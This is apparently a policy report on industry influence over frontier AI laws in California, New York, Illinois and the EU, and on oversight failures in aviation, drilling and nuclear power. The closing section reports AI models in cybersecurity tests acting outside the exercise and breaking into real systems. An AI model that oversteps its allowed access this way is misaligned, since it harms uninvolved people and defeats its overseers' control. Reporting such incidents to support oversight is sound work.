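California's SB 53 included an audit requirement only briefly. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement for independent audits despite objections from technology companies, and approved the bill 9–0 (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). In August the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, complained to Newsom that audits would make the bill unworkable and drive innovation out of California (CTA (2025)). On 5 September legislators removed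 the requirement, which would have taken effect in 2030.

At the same time, they cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm. San Francisco Public Press points out that a company no longer has to report the theft of its code unless physical harm follows. The state most needs to know about the theft of a dangerous model before criminals use it.

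The whistleblower rules also became narrower. They had covered contractors and board members, but now cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press compares them unfavourably with the rules for aviation and railways. Its table overstates the difference by listing warnings given before any harm as unprotected, although the article itself explains that an employee can still report a danger that threatens a catastrophe.

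Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, told a hearing that the changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). His colleague Sunny Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had urged Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing company secrets. Wiener's office said he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". But Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, his office declined to name everyone involved, and the Senate withheld his direct correspondence.

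Other explanations for these changes aren't very convincing. Developers would have paid for the audits, so the cost to the state is a poor reason for dropping them. Lawmakers worried about constitutional limits would more likely have cut the duty to publish, which SB 53 kept, because American courts are wary of forcing companies to publish their opinions. The research group's report doesn't explain the whistleblower changes either, since it recommended protecting contractors.

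The simplest explanation is that Wiener wanted to avoid another veto. If so, companies may have influenced SB 53 through Newsom, or he may have wanted a lighter law anyway.

The industry didn't get everything it wanted. According to the same official analysis, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group still opposed the amended bill. They wanted it to cover models based on their risk, not the developer's size, but legislators had kept the revenue threshold and just raised it from $100 million to $500 million. They also thought the reduced fine was too high.

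### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and determined which companies it covered by the cost of computing power. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

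New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to request a bill that the legislature has passed, and can sign it on the condition that it is later changed through what are called chapter amendments. Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any previous governor, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Lobbyists who have lost in both chambers can therefore still seek changes from the governor.

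Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). OpenAI and Leading the Future, the super PAC that later spent heavily against the bill's co-sponsor Alex Bores, had lobbied her to align the bill with the California law, San Francisco Public Press reports. Bores and his co-sponsor resisted and won back some of the stricter provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

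| | Passed in June 2025 | Effective on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Set by the cost of computing power | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

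New York's final RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in several ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had opposed in California, and it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It also requires companies to disclose who owns them (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The power to write rules could matter more in the long run than the size of the fines, because the office can respond to new dangers without waiting for another bill.

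Hochul said that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This might justify clearer definitions, but it doesn't justify lowering the fine from $10 million to $1 million. A better argument for the changes is that complying with two laws costs companies less when the laws are similar. Hochul may also have worried about federal opposition, since President Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws eight days before she signed.

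The evidence of industry influence is stronger in New York than in California. OpenAI and Leading the Future asked for a particular template, and Governor Hochul proposed nearly the same text. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. But nobody has shown that Hochul would have acted differently without the lobbying.

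New York's experience also shows why the first law of its kind matters. Once California had removed the release ban and cut the fines, companies could make weaker rules in New York sound more appealing by asking for consistency with California.

### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois kept its audit requirement, which suggests that industry does not always win. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

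According to the Springfield Business Journal, TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This was a fair concern, but the bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies SB 315 affects most, both supported it, according to Capitol News Illinois. The trade group's defeat is therefore a weaker test of industry influence than it first appears. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts Illinois with New York, where it says heavy industry influence led legislators to remove an audit requirement. The Springfield Business Journal describes that requirement as a single audit when a company first qualified, so New York's legislators may have removed less than the contrast suggests.

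The two companies may have supported SB 315 because they had become more worried about AI, or because the audits wouldn't change much for them. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which gives companies less reason to oppose the audits. A company that promises little can pass easily, and one that already publishes a detailed plan has most of the paperwork ready.

OpenAI may have cared more about liability. The blog anintent, citing another website, reports that OpenAI had backed a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm caused by their models. The evidence is weak, but accepting audits in return for immunity would make financial sense, because an audit might cost a company a few million dollars a year, while a lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

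A costly rule that became law despite opposition from the largest developers would be a more convincing defeat for the industry. New York's 72-hour deadline comes closest, although it is fairly cheap to meet.

### Federal preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can also seek federal preemption. A federal law can set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, but the fight over AI is mostly about federal laws that would prevent states from being stricter.

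In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what it called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A president can't repeal a state law. According to San Francisco Public Press, the order instead told the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet from states that didn't comply. Another executive order, in June 2026, set up voluntary government reviews of new models. In October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported. A task force can coordinate federal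 agencies, but it can't override a state law.

Congress could do so, and its proposals have become more demanding. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the 269-page bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

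*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing by September. The bill would also override state laws, but it would let the government block unsafe models and would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people. These provisions resemble the strongest parts of SB 1047, so companies that wanted preemption would have to accept much of what many of them had fought in California. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass anything significant on AI before the November elections.

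### Which companies want preemption, and why

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. By April 2026, it had told Illinois senators that it was open to states acting together, though it still preferred federal leadership, according to Capitol News Illinois.

Anthropic also prefers federal rules in principle but has been less willing to wait for them. It told Newsom in 2024 that Congress probably wouldn't act in time, and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban in 2025. His latest proposals would let states set stricter rules in most areas.

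The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some merit. If every state required its own $1 million audit, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on audits, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1%. Worse, states could make incompatible demands, for example if one required a company to publish its test results and another required it to keep them secret.

There is also a democratic argument for preemption. Developers generally sell one model throughout the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting rules for people who never voted for its legislators. States also have less access than the federal government to secret information about biological weapons and foreign hackers.

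Only three states have comprehensive frontier laws so far, and their requirements mostly fit together. A developer can meet most of them by publishing one safety plan, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the same three laws as "essentially a national framework". The second description seems more accurate for frontier safety, although companies also face many state laws on other uses of AI.

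Dickinson would rely less on new statutes at any level of government. He argues that laws written for one technology protect established companies and soon go out of date, and that courts can handle most new harms with general principles such as negligence. His argument is a reason to check whether a federal bill that replaces state safety laws would also block negligence claims, because that would remove the alternative he favours.

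Whether preemption would harm the public depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law with the power to block dangerous models could easily be better than three state laws without it. A three-year freeze on state laws with weak federal rules would be worse, and three years is a long time in a field where the best public model three years ago was GPT-4.

### How strong the evidence of capture is

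The ratings below depend on how well the evidence shows both that industry caused a change and that the change harmed the public.

| Bill | Main change | Who sought it | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, amendments | Narrower enforcement and no new agency | Anthropic and others | Weak: the influence is clear, but several changes improved the bill |
| SB 1047, veto | No law | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and some members of Congress | Moderate: heavy pressure, but Newsom had other possible reasons |
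| SB 53 | Audits removed and the largest fine cut by 90% | Trade groups opposed the audits; who asked for the smaller fine is unknown | Moderate: the timing is suggestive, but key records are secret |
| RAISE Act | Deployment ban removed and fines cut by 90% | Hochul, after lobbying by OpenAI and Leading the Future | Moderate to strong on influence, weaker on harm to the public |
| SB 315 | Yearly audits kept | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill; TechNet opposed the audits | Weak |
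| Federal preemption bills | State laws overridden, with growing federal duties in return | The White House, OpenAI and Leading the Future have sought a national approach | Too early to judge |

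## How the European Union's AI rules changed after 2021

The European Union agreed on binding rules for the most capable AI models in December 2023, almost two years before California did. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each wrote its own version, and the three institutions then settled their differences in private talks called trilogues. A company that failed to persuade one institution could therefore try the other two.

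### OpenAI's paper and the Parliament's version

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. It largely ignored general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, which people can use for thousands of tasks. This left a gap, because employers can use such a model to screen job applicants, and someone has to be responsible when they do.

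In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the proposed AI rules, which Perrigo (2023) published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted officials to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked for exemptions for minor tasks, such as drafting a job description, and for permission to make safety updates without a long official assessment. The last request could easily serve the public, since an assessment could delay a safety fix by months.

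In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June the Parliament had dropped the idea and put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties. It had also removed the amendment that OpenAI disliked, and a campaigner told Perrigo that the company "got what they asked for". OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments. Policymakers also had an independent reason to change course, since the high-risk label would have covered many harmless activities, as the conservative legislator Axel Voss objected.

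Companies had more chances to make their case than anyone else. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share for the year at 78%, so the exact figure depends on the count. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' working format, with a column of Meta's preferred wording that officials could have copied directly.

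### France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable" models, which independent auditors would have checked regularly. In November France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU countries, objected. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Developers would have had to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of their models. TechInformed quotes the three governments' claim that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". IBM had made much the same argument to the US Senate, and rules based on either version would not cover models that escape before anyone uses them.

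The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies, mainly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was only about two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department. President Macron also invited Mistral to dinner with another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that, for the first time in his life, he could say something one week and hear the state make an announcement based on it the next.

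Cédric O, the former digital minister who became Mistral's adviser and shareholder, said while in office in 2022 that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies criticised the Act. He also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Mistral's chief executive. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, but it doesn't show that he broke the ban. His change of mind may have been sincere, since France didn't yet have Mistral to protect in 2022, but he now stood to gain from weaker rules.

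Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with the chancellor. In lobbying papers that the watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI but not the models. The German government then took the same position.

This is stronger evidence of influence than most of the evidence for the American bills, because it includes the companies' requests, the meetings and a government position that matched the requests. But France and Germany also wanted their own AI companies, for jobs and for independence from the United States, so they might have protected Mistral and Aleph Alpha without much persuasion.

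Suspicion grew in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. No one has shown that it was, and Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

### What the final Act says

The law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

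| Who asked | Request | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Don't class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted |
| OpenAI | Exempt minor tasks in hiring and education | Largely granted |
| Microsoft | Remove references to independent experts | Partly granted: developers can do their own tests, but the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| Google | Reject a special tier for the most capable models | Refused |
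| Google and Microsoft | Remove disclosure of copyrighted training material | Mostly refused: a summary is required |
| Aleph Alpha | Regulate uses of AI, not models | Refused |
| France, Germany and Italy | Rely on codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | Partly granted: the duties are binding, but fines could begin only a year after them |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups and the large technology companies had captured the process. Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's praised "significant improvements on the finish line". But the table shows a more mixed result, which depends heavily on which earlier version is used for comparison. The Act is much stricter on general-purpose AI than the 2021 proposal, but weaker than the tier with outside auditors that negotiators discussed in October 2023. The loss of those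 auditors matters most for existential risk, because a developer that tests its own model can miss a danger or play it down.

The threshold initially suited the European start-ups. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above it in March 2024. But training runs keep growing, so the rule covers more developers every year unless the Commission raises the threshold.

### Who helped to write the Code of Practice

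The duty to "mitigate systemic risks" doesn't specify what engineers should do, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that do get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

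Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but developers had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, found that developers attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nearly half of the invited companies were American. Everyone else typed questions into an app and voted on which ones the organisers should answer. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or comment during meetings. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

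According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission's spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with the workshops, which only developers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He pointed out that the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The drafters also needed to know which tests were feasible, and developers were the obvious people to ask. But that didn't require secrecy, and sources told the investigators that other participants never received the workshop minutes they had been promised.

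Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other groups heavily outweighed developers. Those groups did have far more participants, but not far more time with the drafters.

The consultants who helped the Commission run the process also had ties to developers. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mainly organised meetings, but sources said they also summarised written comments for the drafters, and inconvenient arguments can easily be lost in a summary.

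### What changed between the drafts

The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which developers had to assess, and others, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft sent lobbying papers to EU governments arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the second group, and the third draft put it there. Corporate Europe Observatory inferred that the two companies had coordinated, although they could also have copied the wording from a trade association.

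The same draft softened the copyright rules. Developers no longer had to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, but only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The draft also replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final version still required developers that signed to respect website owners' refusals when collecting text from the web, according to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

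Members of the Parliament warned the Commission about the changes and urged it to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Birhane and colleagues, who counted capture mechanisms in the news, describe the Code as diluted at each stage until human-rights protections were optional. However, the companies had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate too. A technology trade association complained on its blog, Project DisCo, that even the third draft strayed from what was agreed in the Act.

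The final Code, published in July 2025, was much firmer on catastrophic risks. Signatories must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to include. A non-profit representative told the investigators that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but far less than the copyright rules. If so, industry influence weakened the Code most in its copyright rules, the part least relevant to existential risk. People more worried about discrimination might argue that the priorities of the prominent safety researchers among the drafters also shaped the Code.

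OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Because the Code was voluntary, developers could bargain over whether to sign it. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) reported in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the drafters didn't concede everything.

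### How technical standards fill in the law

For high-risk uses, two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do a job similar to that of the Code's drafters. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then checks it. If the Commission approves the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, any company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Companies can comply in other ways, but most will follow the standard because that is the safest option.

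The details of a standard can determine how much protection people get. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified men and 5% of qualified women. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't give a number. A standard could set a maximum gap between the two rates, or only require the company to measure the gap and record its response. The second version is cheaper and easier to comply with, but it may leave the women no better off. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for years, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company can meet every requirement while the harm remains.

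Large companies have an advantage in setting standards because the work is slow, expensive and spread over many countries. A company can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has an office, and those bodies vote on the draft standards. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same manager. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation has to present the national body's agreed position but can influence how the body reaches it.

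A charity with one specialist can't keep up with the work on standards. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Who writes them matters more than how many people are listed as participants, because whoever brings a finished draft provides the text that everyone else amends.

Estimates conflict on how much of the European committee comes from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members, mostly through LinkedIn, and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. The committee had more than 200 members, so this count was incomplete, and company employees may be more likely to advertise such work. The European Commission conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority and said that technical standards need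 industry's expertise. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that a survey had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up over half of the committee. The survey may have used different categories, and some of the independents may be consultants with corporate clients. Without a public membership list, outsiders can't check either count.

Industry has also lost an important dispute over the standard for the systems that companies use to manage the quality of their AI. American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it mainly addresses risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people that concern the Act. Seven Commission officials now follow the committee's work, and the EU pays consumer groups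 and trade unions to take part.

Secrecy remains a problem. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho welcomed the Commission's cooperation but still wanted to know whether it could make the standards bodies publish more. The committee's agendas, minutes and membership were not public.

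### The Digital Omnibus

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year. Other standards were also late, and companies were due to start following the high-risk rules in August 2026 without them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the August deadline.

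The Omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as hiring, education and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned "nudification" apps, which generate intimate images of people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

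Late standards are a good reason for some delay. The law firm CMS also points to late official guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. A company facing an undefined duty may spend heavily on the wrong precautions, and small companies can least afford that mistake. But the delay wasn't inevitable, because the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

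Companies could also benefit from a delay that they had helped to cause. Some interviewees in *Bias baked in* suspected that large technology companies were slowing the European committee on purpose, though they offered no proof, and writing standards for fundamental rights would have been slow anyway. The Commission had first proposed linking the new start dates to when the standards were ready, up to a final deadline. The fixed dates in the final law are better in this respect, because companies can't postpone their duties by slowing the committee's work.

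In 2025, dozens of European start-ups also openly called for a pause in enforcing the Act, according to BeBeez. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over €35 million on EU lobbying that year. European leaders had reasons to listen because they were already worried about falling behind America and China. Companies had spent years encouraging these worries, so they are hard to separate from lobbying.

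The machinery exemption looks more like a concession to particular firms. The Omnibus moved most AI in machines from the Act's direct requirements to the machinery rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, which is that the two sets of rules might overlap. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* links the change to lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and by Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Removing duplicate paperwork would be sensible, so the case for capture depends on whether the machinery rules end up protecting workers less well than the Act would have.

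Legislators rejected at least one of the Commission's proposals to relax the rules. The proposal would have let companies skip registering a system in a public database if they judged it not to be high-risk. The law firm Freshfields reports that companies must still register these systems, though with less paperwork, so a company that wrongly exempts itself will at least leave a record.

Pressure from the US government probably explains less of the Omnibus than the timing suggests. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the Code of Practice, and reportedly urged it to pause the Act. But the Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in force and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers. American companies build most of the models that those duties cover, so if the Commission had mainly wanted to please the US government,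 it would have postponed those duties first.

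## How oversight can fail after a law is passed

A safety law can stop working even if its text never changes. The agency in charge may start with too few engineers and too little access to companies' systems, so it relies on the companies' own tests. Officials who read those tests for years tend to adopt the assumptions behind them, including which accidents are too unlikely to plan for. When something goes wrong, they hesitate to punish the company, partly because they accepted its tests and partly because they need its help with the next ones.

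This decline is corrosive capture only if industry influence caused it. Budget cuts can cause the same decline without any lobbying. Official inquiries into three disasters, in aviation, oil drilling and nuclear power, found that weak oversight had combined with a technical fault, but industry's role was much clearer in some cases than in others.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The technical fault lay in MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

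Oversight failed in the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane. The FAA lets employees paid by Boeing do much of the certification work on its behalf. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure while doing the FAA's work.

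A US House committee found in September 2020 that this arrangement had kept vital facts from the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and the FAA officials who let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual didn't know about the change.

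A fault in one sensor harmed passengers because the people checking the design never saw the evidence that it was dangerous. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix them. The FAA still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

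The House committee couldn't establish that FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done the work themselves. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound, and doubted that a fuller certification process would have produced a safer plane. Delegation also has a good record overall. American passenger airlines had almost no fatal accidents between 2010 and 2024, when manufacturers were doing much of the certification work.

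### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well had failed. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this, and emergency valves on the sea floor then failed to shut off the well.

The Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge, had no rule requiring the crew to run the test or explaining how to read it. President Obama's commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, blamed this partly on the agency's conflicting jobs, since it collected billions of dollars from the drilling it was supposed to make safe. The agency was also badly short of staff. A review by its parent department counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with five for 23 off the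 Pacific coast.

When the agency tried to make companies report more warning signs, such as gas leaks, an industry association objected strongly and the White House resisted. The agency's fines were also too small to matter, at most $35,000 a day for each violation, while the rig cost BP about $1 million a day to run.

A clear rule on the pressure test might have made the crew stop before the accident, but the commission couldn't prove it. It had no power to compel witnesses, some of the men involved in the test were dead, and experts had not finished examining the emergency valves. The commission also couldn't show how much of the agency's weakness came from industry influence, and in a later study Carrigan attributed much of the responsibility to voters and legislators. Government investigators found that inspectors in the agency's Lake Charles office had accepted gifts from oil companies,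 but a different office oversaw the well where the accident happened.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could withstand a tsunami of about six metres. The tsunami that hit it on 11 March 2011 was more than twice as high. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical switchboards, the cooling systems lost power, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it ordered more research instead of protecting the plant. In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that regulators had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off all power. They never made TEPCO act. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials lacked the companies' expertise.

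In the early 1990s, another regulator had considered whether plants should prepare for a long power cut, and it asked the power companies to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary. This is a very clear case of officials adopting an industry's assumptions, and the commission described the regulators as captives of the companies they oversaw. TEPCO could have moved some generators uphill or made their rooms watertight, so a firm regulator might have prevented the meltdowns.

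The commission couldn't rule out that the earthquake had damaged the first reactor before the tsunami arrived, because radiation kept investigators away from the equipment. If it had, keeping the generators dry might not have saved that reactor. Japan's new nuclear regulator later judged such damage unlikely.

### Why disasters can't show the rate

These cases are good evidence that weak oversight can contribute to a catastrophe. But people study them because a catastrophe happened, so they don't show how often weak oversight contributes to one. Suppose that 100 dangerous industries each have a regulator, and that three of the industries suffer a disaster, all under captured regulators. If six regulators are captured, half of the industries they oversee suffer a disaster, but if 60 are captured, only 5% do. Someone who read only the three disaster reports couldn't tell which rate was correct.

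Investigators also look much harder after an accident. If they looked as hard at agencies whose industries have been fine, they would probably find too few inspectors and overly friendly officials at many of them. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima and had the same regulators, but it survived because its owner had built it on higher ground. To estimate how often capture leads to disaster, researchers would need to choose a sample of regulators without knowing which ones had disasters, then compare captured agencies with independent ones. AI safety regulators haven't existed long enough to provide such a sample.

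### AI testers need the companies' permission

In the United States, much government testing of frontier AI still depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test new models before release, and the reviews that President Trump's June 2026 order set up are also voluntary. A company that dislikes the results can refuse next time, so testers who want to keep their access have a reason to soften a harsh report.

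Testers don't always give in to this pressure. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a report that was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos 5 it had asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The report also embarrassed the institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access and no longer does so by default.

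Preparing for an outside check can also turn up problems that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. It found a fourth only after it began assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

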